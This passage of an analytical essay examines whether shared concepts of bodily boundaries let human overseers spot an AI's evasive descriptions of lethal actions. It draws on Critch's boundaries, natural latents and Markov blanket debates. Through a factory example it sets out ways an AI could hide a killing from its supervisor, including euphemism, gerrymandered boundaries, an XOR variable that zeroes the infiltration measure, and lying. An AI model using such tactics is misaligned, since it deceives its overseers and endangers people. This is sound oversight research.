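# Whether Shared Boundary Concepts Let Human Overseers Recognize an AI's Evasive Redescriptions

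## The claim and its terms

People who supervise an AI system often approve or reject its proposed actions based on written descriptions. A system trying to do something forbidden could therefore describe the act without mentioning what makes it forbidden. Suppose an AI that runs a factory submits each operation to a shift supervisor for approval, and it proposes to "redistribute 70 kg of water and carbon compounds in bay 4". A worker who weighs 70 kg is standing in bay 4, and his body is almost entirely water and carbon compounds. The description is accurate, but it omits that the operation would kill him.

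The proposal is an evasive redescription, meaning a description of an action, true or false, that serves the describer by leaving out the feature that makes the action objectionable. The supervisor is the overseer, meaning a person or group entitled to review an AI's actions and stop them. Several writers on AI safety have contributed parts of an argument that people have a defence against such redescriptions. If the supervisor and the AI draw the same boundaries between things, and in particular if both treat the worker's skin as the edge of something distinct from the rest of the bay, then she can translate the proposal back into ordinary terms, see that the operation goes through that edge, and object. Much of the argument's appeal is that the supervisor and the AI can disagree about values and almost everything else, provided they agree on where the worker ends.

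### What a boundary is

This use of the word "boundary" comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) uses "boundaries" to mean "the approximate causal separation of regions", whether in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In each case, events on the inside depend mostly on other things inside, and outside influence comes in by a few routes, such as the gate in the fence or the open ports in the firewall. The separation is only approximate, since heat and some drugs can get through skin. Lakin (2023), in the reference page *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, repeats Critch's warning that a boundary in this sense is more than an arbitrary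 constraint or a social norm. "No entry to bay 4 during cleaning" is a norm that the factory could drop, whereas the worker's skin separates his insides from the bay whatever the rules are.

A boundary crossing is an outside influence on a system's interior that does not pass through the channels the system controls. A press that closes on a worker crosses his boundary, whereas a foreman's shout does not, because it affects him through his hearing and judgement. davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple) considered some harder cases in a reply under the post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. In his view, ordinary speech does not cross a boundary, but a sound that causes damage does. Encasing someone's house in concrete while he is inside probably does, destroying his sources of food almost surely does not, and withholding a cure from a dying man definitely does not. He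 adds that a rule against crossings would therefore need a handful of positive goals beside it, such as supplying clean water and food.

That limits the argument from the start. An AI that let the factory's drinking water run out might kill the worker without crossing any boundary, and a supervisor who looked only for crossings would have nothing to report. A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) describes a larger version of the same problem, in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Another critic, commenting on the *Agent membranes* post, suspects that any definition of a boundary either leaves easy ways to destroy a person without piercing it or is so wide that people have to pierce one another's boundaries all the time. Skin seems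 narrow enough to avoid the second problem, but it doesn't cover thirst, neglect or abandonment.

Not every crossing is wrong. Critch takes respecting a boundary to mean approaching it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses a surgeon who cuts into a consenting patient to remove a tumour, and whom an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop. If the worker in bay 4 had collapsed and the AI proposed to have a medic inject him with adrenaline, the supervisor should recognize the injection as a crossing and approve it. Recognizing a crossing gives her a reason to ask what is going on, but whether she should refuse depends on further facts.

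### Why an AI might draw the line in the same place

A shared boundary concept is a way of dividing system from surroundings that the overseer and the AI both use and apply to the same cases. The main reason to expect one is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) begins by observing that most of the detail in a physical thing makes no difference a short distance away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the gearbox needs to know only the angle through which the gear has turned. For balls bouncing in a box, a simple model of a gas, the total energy, the number of balls and the volume are enough, because the chaotic motion soon wipes out all other information about where each ball was and how fast it moved.

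Wentworth built three claims on this. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn approximately the same summaries. He presented the claims as a hypothesis that nobody yet had the tools to test.

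To predict the next ten minutes in bay 4 of the factory, an AI could in principle track 70 kg of compounds. It would predict far better, with much less computation, by tracking one person who walks about and steps aside when a forklift beeps. If the hypothesis is right, an AI good enough to run the plant has probably learned something close to the supervisor's concept of a person, whatever words it uses in the proposal.

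A commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubts this, distinguishing useful abstractions from unique ones. Many ways of summarizing a thing may help to predict it, and people and an AI should end up with the same one only if it is uniquely natural. The commenter thinks the existence of competing schools in science counts against uniqueness. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth takes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, to reject the hypothesis, and gives him about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. Yudkowsky's reply is more qualified. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because the concept of an electron is purely predictive. He expects less agreement on concepts related to actions, and much less on concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings.

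The edge of a human body seems to be a predictive concept, since piercing it changes what the body does next. Consent seems much closer to the kinds of concepts that Yudkowsky doubts an AI would share. An AI might therefore agree with the supervisor about where the worker's body ends and still have no usable concept of the worker's permission. Critch has defined boundaries formally, and *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee a translation from one agent's concepts into another's.

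### The five conditions

Spelled out, the argument has five conditions, and the worker is safe on the strength of it only if all of them hold.

1. The overseer and the AI share the boundary concept.
2. The facts reach the overseer.
3. The overseer can translate the description in time.
4. The overseer's verdict survives argument.
5. Someone can act on the verdict.

Without the shared concept, the AI's model of bay 4 contains nothing that corresponds to a person. It might group the worker with forklifts and pallets as movable mass. If the supervisor then asks whether the operation endangers any worker, the AI can answer no without lying. Wentworth describes an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system, and an AI that aimed to keep "humans" around would replace them with something that needed fewer resources and met its own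 idea of the word. With a camera in the bay, the supervisor could still see the crossing for herself, but she would lose the easiest check available, asking the AI and getting an answer in terms she understands.

An overseer can understand a concept and still lack the facts needed to apply it. The supervisor is in an office two floors up, the camera in bay 4 is dark, and the roster lists the worker as on his break. She knows what a person is, but she can't tell from "70 kg of water and carbon compounds" that one is in the bay, because the description would fit a drum of spoiled syrup equally well.

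A translation that contains all the information still fails if there is too much of it to review. An overseer might, for example, have ninety seconds to approve the same operation written as four thousand lines of valve settings and motor torques. Another AI could summarize the plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad hopes that AI assistants can help people understand formal descriptions, but he warns in the discussion below the post that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the description itself, since such outputs are often untruthful.

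Suppose the supervisor does understand, and points out that there is a man in bay 4. The AI replies that the man accepted the risk in his contract, that the injury will be slight, and that a halt would burst a boiler and kill eleven people next door. Each of these claims would matter if it were true. The case of the medic shows that a good supervisor must be willing to change her mind, so the condition is that her verdict should hold up against bad arguments, including those of a system that argues better than she does. In the reply where he sorted the hard cases, davidad called advertising and persuasion a weak point of the boundaries idea, because they work through the ordinary flow of information to the senses. One remedy he floated is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, but this would also cut off the explanations an overseer depends on.

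A verdict can be correct and firm but still useless. For example, the stop button might take two seconds to work when the press takes only one to close. Or the supervisor might only be able to file an objection, while a plant manager with a delivery due makes the final decision.

### Recognizing, contesting and constraining

Overseers recognize an evasive redescription when they see that it hides a boundary crossing. They contest it when they challenge it with reasons, and they constrain the AI when they prevent the action. The shared concept, the facts and a timely translation all affect recognition, while resistance to argument affects contesting and the power to act affects constraint. Each step can happen without the next. The supervisor might see what the proposal means but keep quiet because her bonus depends on output, or she might object and win on every point but still fail to stop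 the press from closing.

Something can also constrain the AI without anyone recognizing an evasive redescription. Many industrial machines have a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the power when an object interrupts it. A light curtain would save the worker even if no one had read the proposal. So an accident-free record at a factory with good interlocks is weak evidence that shared concepts protected anyone.

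Critch's writing is relevant to the AI's side of the same gap. He thinks norms about boundaries stand out because the boundary itself is not a matter of opinion, so a person who reflects on a norm about skin can easily imagine many others reflecting on the same norm. That is a reason to expect common ground when the supervisor objects, but not to expect obedience. Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and follow such norms, and he points out that people already have these norms and still treat each other badly.

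### Three kinds of redescription, and honest mistakes

"Redistribute 70 kg of water and carbon compounds" is a true but uninformative description, so the supervisor has no error to find. She has to redescribe the compounds as a man, and a concept of a person that she and the AI share gives her what she needs to do this. The argument fits this kind of case best.

An AI can also redraw the boundary. Suppose it openly says that a worker is in the bay, but claims that he is part of the production line during his shift, so moving him is an internal adjustment of the factory and crosses no boundary. This is a gerrymandered boundary, a line drawn so that an action doesn't count as a crossing. The supervisor and the AI agree on the facts, so she needs a reason why the skin counts as a boundary and the AI's line does not. Critch's definition provides one: the worker's body keeps working as a unit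 when he goes home at six, but the supposed unit of man and machine does not. This argument works well for bodies but is weaker elsewhere. A commenter under the dialogue between Lakin and davidad observes that several boundaries may be workable for property or a town's sovereignty, and that the choice among them depends on culture and local law. The commenter finds awkward cases even for bodies, such as how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it counts as a violation. Where people have to choose the boundary, an AI can argue for the one that suits it.

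The most direct method is to state something false, such as "Bay 4 is empty." Shared concepts don't protect the supervisor from this. She and the AI may mean exactly the same thing by "empty", and that shared meaning is why the lie misleads her. She needs a source of information that the AI does not control, such as a camera on a separate circuit or going downstairs to look.

An AI with nothing to hide could also write all of these sentences. The plant's inventory software might list every load by its chemical constituents, a faulty sensor might have shown the bay as empty, or the AI might have learned what a production line is from floor plans that count the operator as a component. The wording is evasive if the AI's model includes a man in the bay and the supervisor would have refused a proposal that mentioned him. If the model includes no one there, the AI is merely wrong. She cannot tell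 which from the text alone. She can test it a little by telling the AI that someone is in the bay and watching whether it withdraws the plan or tries to rephrase it, but a careful deceiver would also withdraw it. She should stop the press either way. The distinction affects what she does next, because a mistake needs a repair, while an evasion casts doubt on every other proposal in the queue.

davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, takes a similar view of deceptive systems in general. A deceptive system that is harmful must at some point do something harmful, he argues, so a good enough scoring rule can look for the harm and leave the motive alone. A commenter answered that some systems would very probably find inputs on which the rule reports that all is well while the harm goes ahead. This is the factory problem again, with a scoring rule in the supervisor's chair. davidad granted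 the point for most scoring rules. A rule that resisted such tricks, he thought, would have to rest on natural abstractions that reliably pick out at least the worst outcomes, and people would have to discover them.

### Where the argument comes from

The whole argument does not seem to have a single author. Critch supplied the notion of a boundary, and Wentworth the reason to expect an AI to share it. In a December 2022 post on the Open Agency Architecture, davidad proposed that prohibitions built from such simple concepts might be enough for safety. He called this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). He conjectured that there is a "human-understandable set of features" of the ways the world might unfold, that keeping them all near zero, where zero can be thought of as no damage, makes human survival very likely, and that technology within scientific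 reach can keep them there. He was optimistic largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress in formalizing boundaries.

Safety in this sense is a minimal standard. In Lakin's compilation, two other writers explaining the plan report that a rule against boundary crossings would prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

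In *Reframing inner alignment*, davidad gave another reason for interest in boundaries. He wanted a safety property that he could state relative to "alien and shifting predictive ontologies", that is, for an AI whose concepts are strange to people and change as it learns. This requires less of the AI than Wentworth's hypothesis does, since most of its concepts can be foreign to people. But the boundary concept has to stay the same while the others change. If an AI revised its concept of a person during an upgrade, the supervisor's translation of that concept would no longer work.

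davidad has since changed his plans. In March 2024 he added a note to the 2022 post calling it largely outdated and pointing readers to Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes his mounting hope that some existing AI systems are already aligned enough to go on improving in a good direction, a hope that rests on the character of the systems more than on any check from outside.

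The main check in the 2022 plan was software that would test an AI's policy mathematically against a formal model of the world. A commenter's summary of the plan comes closer than any of the other texts to the argument about redescription. According to the summary, whatever a hostile AI tried, at least one model in a large set would register what the AI "was hoping to slip past us", and the policy would fail the test. There, a model detects the evasion, whereas the factory supervisor has only a sentence in a queue and may have to defend her reading of it against the system that wrote it. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis does not settle whether a person in her position could detect the evasion as the model does.

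## What the mathematics of shared concepts guarantees

The factory supervisor relies on two assumptions that she would have trouble proving. The first is that an operation that kills a worker differs from a harmless one however the two are described. The second is that an AI able to predict what happens in bay 4 must have something in its model that matches her concept of a living worker. Critch's formal definition of a boundary bears on the first assumption, and a theorem by Wentworth and David Lorell bears on the second. Both work well against an AI that merely renames things, but less well against one that picks its own variables.

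### Critch's measure of a crossing

Critch describes the world as a sequence of complete states, each depending only on the one before. He splits every state into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the interior of the living system, such as the worker's organs and brain.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the interior mostly controls, such as his hands and voice.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the surroundings mostly control, such as his retinas and the nerve endings in his skin.
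- E, the environment, is everything else, including the press and the AI.

A and P together form what Critch calls a directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so someone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. Critch's version is "directed" because influence enters through P and leaves through A.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. He calls the inward leak infiltration, and at each moment t it equals

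I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

The subscripts t and t+1 mean the present moment and the next. I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose an observer knows everything about the worker's interior, actions and senses right now. Infiltration measures how much better she could predict his next interior state and next action if she also looked at the rest of the bay. It is zero if looking wouldn't help. Critch combines the values for all moments into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. He defines exfiltration as the same kind of leak in the other direction, as when a device reads someone's thoughts without waiting for him to speak.

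*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, equates a boundary violation with infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Critch's own account also requires that the boundary and the interior together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. The two parts are connected because infiltration must be zero if a decision rule that takes only V, A and P as inputs predicts the worker perfectly.

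Critch also uses the decision rule to explain consent. He imagines two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, opening their membranes to exchange DNA. DNA crosses each membrane, but he counts no violation because each cell opened up in accordance with its own decision rule. The same reasoning covers a worker who holds out his arm to the medic. But the formal account doesn't explain why the medic may inject a worker who has collapsed and is deciding nothing.

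The length of a time step, which Critch left open and did not think crucial, seems to matter more than he allows. A press crushing a worker touches his skin before it reaches his ribs. With steps of a millisecond, the state of the skin would show each stage of the crushing before the interior changed, so infiltration might be near zero. Infiltration is high with steps of a second, because the press reaches the interior without any sign of it in the earlier state of the worker's senses. The requirement about decision-making handles this case better, because no rule that described the worker a second earlier still describes him after the press has closed.

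### An interior chosen to hide the crossing

Suppose the only thing that varies in the bay is whether the AI closes the press. E is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and an observer who hasn't looked considers both values equally likely. V is the worker's state a minute later, 1 if he is dead and 0 if he is alive. V equals E with probability 0.9, whichever value E takes. This symmetry is unrealistic, since it means one worker in ten dies with the press open, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The worker starts out alive and gets no warning, so the observer can learn nothing about E from his present state, and infiltration reduces to the mutual information between E and V.

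Before she looks at the press, the observer is as uncertain about V as about a fair coin, which is 1 bit. Once she has looked, her best guess will be wrong one time in ten, and the uncertainty left is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

So E carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about V. This number measures influence but not whether the influence is good, so it would be the same for a machine that revived the worker as reliably as the press kills him.

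If the AI renames the outcomes, calling a dead worker "reorganized" and a living one "unreorganized", the probabilities don't change, and E still carries 0.531 bits. Mutual information depends on which cases a description distinguishes, so a euphemism that still distinguishes the dead from the living can't lower it.

The AI can do better by changing the variable. Let N = V XOR E, which is 0 when V and E match and 1 when they differ. N records whether the worker's state differed from what one would expect given the press's action. N is 1 with probability 0.1 whether the press closes or stays open, so E carries 0 bits about N. If the AI calls N "the interior", it can truthfully report that the operation has no effect on the interior. The crossing no longer appears in the measure, but the AI has lost no information, because anyone who has both N and E can recover V as N XOR E. Its predictions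 are the same as those of a model built on V.

Critch's four-part division does not exclude this. He requires the parts to account for the whole state of the world without counting anything twice, and E and N do that as well as E and V, as long as the press still shows what it did. He also allows parts that don't correspond to separate regions of space. A search for the division with the least infiltration would select N over V. The infiltration measure therefore doesn't rule N out, though the decision-making requirement probably does, since the fit between a press and a man's condition doesn't decide anything.

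An AI could also make the number small by being predictable. If it is 99% certain to close the press, E carries only about 0.025 bits about V, and at 100% it carries none, although the worker is in more danger than before. Mutual information measures how the outcome varies with the action, and here the action hardly varies. A critic who considered applying Critch's measure to Lenia, a simulated world of gliding patterns, found a more general form of this problem. Someone has to choose the probability distribution over histories of the world, and the choice seems subjective. In a world with a single undisturbed glider, many arbitrary divisions would have low infiltration by accident. The critic proposed starting from the causal mechanisms in the world and asking what interventions would do. The supervisor would then compare what happens if the press closes with what happens if it doesn't,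 whatever the AI intends.

### When one agent's concepts must translate into another's

N is a good variable for prediction. The reason to reject it comes from *Natural Latents*, in which Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who have each learned a model of the same environment. Each agent explains its observations with latent variables, which it does not observe directly, and the two agents may use entirely different ones. Here, the supervisor is one agent and the AI is the other. The first observation, X₁, is the worker's pulse and the second, X₂, is his breath, each recorded only as present or absent.

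Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on predictions, so both assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. The agents must also divide what they observe into the same parts, but they can disagree about anything else. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it explains the whole connection between the observations. For example, the worker's pulse and breath nearly always stop together, and V mediates between them because once the supervisor knows that the worker is alive, she learns nothing more about whether he is breathing by feeling his pulse. The observations only need to be independent given the latent in the agent's own model.

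The second condition, redundancy, is that each observation alone is enough to determine the latent. V meets this condition too, since either the pulse or the breath shows whether the worker is alive. A third observation, such as movement, would also show this if he moved whenever he was alive. With two observations, redundancy means that the latent can still be recovered if either one is missing. With three or more, the paper's condition is stricter than requiring that the latent be recoverable after the loss of any one, because each observation must be enough by itself. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent of a gas in equilibrium, since it can be determined from any part of the container and accounts for everything that distant parts have in common.

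Their main theorem is that the supervisor can be sure her latent is a function of the AI's latent, whichever mediating latent the AI uses, if and only if hers is natural. Her latent is a function of the AI's if the value of the AI's latent determines the value of hers.

One direction has a short proof. By redundancy, the supervisor can compute V from the pulse alone and also from the breath alone, and the two answers always agree. By mediation, pulse and breath are independent once the AI's latent is fixed, so the two answers are independent too. Two quantities that always agree and are also independent cannot vary, so fixing the AI's latent also fixes V. For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the AI could use a trivial latent, the pulse itself, which counts as a mediator because nothing about the pulse remains to be explained once it is known. The AI could equally use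 the breath. If the supervisor's latent must be a function of whatever mediator the AI chooses, it must be a function of the pulse alone and of the breath alone, which is redundancy.

N fails both redundancy and mediation. It fails redundancy as badly as possible, because N is 1 with probability 0.1 whether the worker is alive or dead. V therefore carries 0 bits about N, and no examination of his body can reduce the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about N. N fails mediation because an AI whose only latent was N could not explain why the pulse and the breath stop together, which would leave one full bit of dependence between them. To predict as well as the supervisor does, the AI must keep more than N, such as the pair N and E, which determines V.

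The first proposal's description, "70 kg of water and carbon compounds", fails for a different reason. The mass in the bay is 70 kg whether the man is alive or dead. Anyone can infer a constant like this from any observation, but it doesn't explain why pulse and breath occur together.

| What the AI calls the interior | Bits E carries about it | Uncertainty left after checking the pulse | Pulse–breath dependence left unexplained |
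|---|---|---|---|
| V, alive or dead | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| V with new labels | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| N = V XOR E | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Total mass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros in the V rows depend on recording pulse and breath only as present or absent. If they are recorded as rates per minute, they rise together when the worker climbs a ladder, which V alone doesn't explain. The translation still holds, because a more basic theorem in the paper requires redundancy of the supervisor's latent and requires mediation only of the AI's latent. The AI's model therefore still determines whether the worker is alive, even if it must also represent how hard he is working.

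### How much error the theorem tolerates

Real observations rarely determine anything exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the result for approximate latents. The mediation error is the number of bits of dependence between observations that the AI's latent leaves unexplained. The redundancy error is the number of bits of uncertainty about the supervisor's latent that remain after one observation. Given the AI's latent, the remaining uncertainty about the supervisor's latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

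A coin of unknown bias illustrates this. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

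The average uncertainty is small, and almost all of it comes from the roughly 6% of cases where the coin's bias is close to one half, so that either side is about equally likely to be the majority. The concept of a living person might similarly translate almost perfectly in ordinary cases but poorly for someone with severe hypothermia whose pulse nobody can feel. An AI looking for an excuse would have reason to focus on cases where the concept translates poorly.

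In the online discussion of the paper, however, one author acknowledged that the theorems are not always robust when the agents agree only approximately on predictions. This matters for oversight because an AI worth worrying about may predict the bay much better than the supervisor. The author expects other versions of the result, including one based on the lengths of computer programs, to avoid the problem. A commenter doubted that the program-length version does, since it seems to require both agents to observe the same data.

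A natural latent also may not exist. It must be a quantity that each separate observation determines and that accounts for everything the observations share, and many systems have no such quantity. Wentworth and Lorell previously worked with a looser kind of latent that the observations did not have to determine. They believed they had proved that a strict natural latent exists wherever a looser one does, but then found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open.

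There are reasons to expect a strict one for living bodies. One case in the paper is a system in which some features persist over a period while everything else gets scrambled. Its starting and ending states both reveal the persistent features and share little else. Over ten minutes in bay 4, the worker's posture and hand positions change many times, but he normally stays alive. Two camera images taken ten minutes apart would both show that he is alive, and the models of two quite different observers would both include that fact.

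### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns what the AI's model contains, and it does not require the AI to describe its plans in terms of V. An AI with both N and E in its model can mention N to the supervisor and leave out E, and N alone gives her 0 bits of information about whether the man will live. The translation she needs exists, but it takes the AI's whole latent as input, and she has received only part of it.

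Redundancy does at least suggest a test. The supervisor can insist that the AI name an interior whose state she could check by examining the worker, without the record of what the press did. V passes this test and N fails it, and she can see that without sharing any values with the AI.

The test is weaker against the claim that the worker is part of the production line. "The line is running" is a reasonable natural latent over the conveyor's motion and the motor's hum, because each reveals it. The AI can describe the line in natural terms and never mention the worker. Most scenes contain many natural latents over different observations, and the theorem applies only to the observations someone has chosen. The supervisor has to be the one to include the worker's pulse and breath.

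The theorem also does not ensure that a person could carry out the translation. A function in the mathematical sense may be a lookup table too large to store. The AI's latent might be an encrypted copy of the pulse record, which would satisfy mediation and determine V but be useless to anyone without the key. Wentworth and Lorell claim only "translatability in principle", and leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents.

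Some morally important boundaries are probably not natural latents. Whether the worker consented to an injection, for example, is hard to determine from any single observation. He might sign a form while objecting aloud, or agree in the morning and change his mind by noon without telling anyone. A commenter on the paper argued more generally that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't come close to determining. Two agents could make identical predictions about every sensor reading and still have no guaranteed translation between their concepts of such things.

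Replying to a question about uses in AI safety, one of the authors warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. The author said the plan was to work out the core of a theory of agency first and put it into practice afterwards. The theorem's assumptions suggest why applying it directly is risky. A language model observes pieces of text, nobody has shown that it and a supervisor make the same predictions about a factory bay, and nobody can point to the part of the network that serves as its latent. *Natural Latents* does cite signs that neural networks and people arrive at similar concepts, but that evidence is about particular systems, and researchers have to gather it by experiment.

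### The dispute over Markov blankets

Critch is one of several writers who use Markov blankets to mark the edges of living things. The best known is the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle describes organisms as systems that maintain their own blankets. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that this use conflates two ideas. They call the first a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a feature of a diagram of statistical dependence, and consists of a variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The second, which they call a Friston blanket, is a physical boundary in the world. Inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires additional premises, and in their view most of the argument depends on those premises.

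Their first reason is that someone has to choose the interior before anyone can calculate the blanket. In a diagram of twenty variables, choosing a different variable as the interior produces a different blanket, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either choice. They find the same thing in Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, where a blanket seems to form, like a cell membrane, around a cluster of particles. Friston had selected the eight most densely connected elements as the interior, and he counted only electrochemical influences between particles, ignoring the simulation's mechanical forces.

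Their second reason comes from the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also send those neurons a command. If an analyst takes the brain's command as the interior, the blanket includes the command's direct effect, the firing of the spinal neurons, and the other direct cause of that firing, the hammer. This makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. Starting from the spinal neurons instead creates a similar problem, because anyone else who kicks the leg is another cause of its movement. In bay 4, a press that pushes a worker's arm shares an effect with the worker's own muscles, so a naive blanket around his motor commands would include the press. An AI could cite this calculation to justify calling the worker and the press one unit.

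Bruineberg and colleagues add that the diagram depends on how finely the modeller divides things. The hammer strikes a tendon rather than a neuron, and there is usually another cause between any two. They conclude that nobody can simply detect a blanket and use it to settle where an organism ends.

Critch avoids part of this because he doesn't claim that a blanket is enough, and he openly adds self-perpetuating decision-making as a further premise. But that premise is also what excluded N and what separates the worker from the supposed unit of man and press. The supervisor's case therefore depends on a claim about what keeps itself going, which she would have to defend. A reply published with the critique argues that nobody should expect a theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that auxiliary assumptions can be well motivated. This seems right for bodies. For the argument about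 redescription, other interiors can exist, but the supervisor and the AI must start from the same one.

Other critics question whether organisms have stable blankets. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that in biological agents the Markov property "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) goes further, on the grounds that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how close the inside and outside are to being independent there. This is close to Critch's measure, which is already a matter of degree. The constant rebuilding of skin is a much smaller problem for a supervisor than for a theory of life, because the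 worker's skin renews itself over weeks, while the press closes in a second.

Movement looked like a worse problem. In November 2023 Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, posted *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, which makes an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose each variable in a model of physics describes one place at one time. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. If the worker steps left when a forklift beeps and stays put otherwise, no fixed set contains all of him and nothing else in both cases. Learning which way he went doesn't help, because a blanket describes the model before anyone fills in the values. A modeller could instead give the worker his own variable that follows him, but Demski pointed out that this requires already knowing what the worker is, so the blanket is no longer needed to find him.

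Wentworth replied that the argument works only against "structural" blankets, which cut a given diagram in two. In the general definition, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another. The temperature of the worker's skin and the light falling on it are such variables, since they are functions of the underlying physics and move with him across the bay. Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed. A commenter noted that Critch's notation already allows a boundary to move, because Critch computes the boundary's state from the state of the whole world, and that computation can pick out different places at different times.

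The withdrawal left some questions open. Wentworth thought the simplest version of the idea still lacks an account of where the agent is, and the discussion of *Formalizing «Boundaries»* stalled on a similar problem. One commenter proposed modelling a grasshopper by its own properties, such as its hunger and its distance from food, so that a jump changes those properties but not its boundary. Someone replied by asking how an AI system would locate those properties. Demski had seen no fundamental obstacle to a suitable definition even before he changed his mind. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he says he would like to find a mathematical account of trying not to violate another agent's boundary.

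His remaining worry is that a blanket made of arbitrary random variables may lose the distinction between inward and outward sides, which Critch's blanket has because he builds it from a causal model. Mutual information can't restore that distinction because it is symmetrical. In the example above, E and V each carry 0.531 bits about the other. The number would be the same if the worker's collapse had tripped a sensor and closed the press, so the supervisor needs the causal model to tell the two cases apart.

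## What the philosophy of action says about redescribing a killing

Even if the supervisor and the AI share the concept of a person, they can disagree about what the AI has proposed. Both might accept that there is a man in bay 4, that his skin is his boundary, and that he will die when the press closes. The AI could still answer that it proposed to redistribute 70 kg of water and carbon compounds, not to kill him, and that his death is a side effect it regrets. Unlike the XOR variable, this answer hides nothing from her. The AI claims that she should judge its action under one true description rather than another, and philosophers have argued over claims like this for more than half a century.

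### One action, many descriptions

The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that a single action can have many true descriptions. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, illustrates this with someone who turns a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills a man. She may have moved her hand only once, and turning the trolley and killing the man were the same action. Each effect of the movement gives another way to describe what she did.

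On the same view, an action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. For example, a foreman flips a switch, which turns on the lights and wakes a mechanic asleep behind the boiler. If he did not know the mechanic was there, he turned on the lights intentionally but did not wake the mechanic intentionally, although these were the same action.

The AI likewise sends one signal, and by sending it closes the press, redistributes the compounds and kills the worker. These are three descriptions of the same action, so the proposal can leave out the killing without being a lie.

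Although redistributing the compounds is the same action as killing the worker, the supervisor can't infer that an AI that intends the first also intends the second. Jonathan Bennett (1980) points out in *Morality and Consequences* that this inference proves too much. Turning the trolley is also killing the man on the side track, yet someone who turned it away from a crowd could reasonably say that she foresaw his death without intending it.

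### The man in the cave mouth

An agent's intention matters most in the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to the doctrine, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The usual example compares a tactical bomber, who destroys a munitions plant and foresees that people nearby will die, with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine can permit the first raid if the military gain is large enough, and forbid the second even when the death toll is the same.

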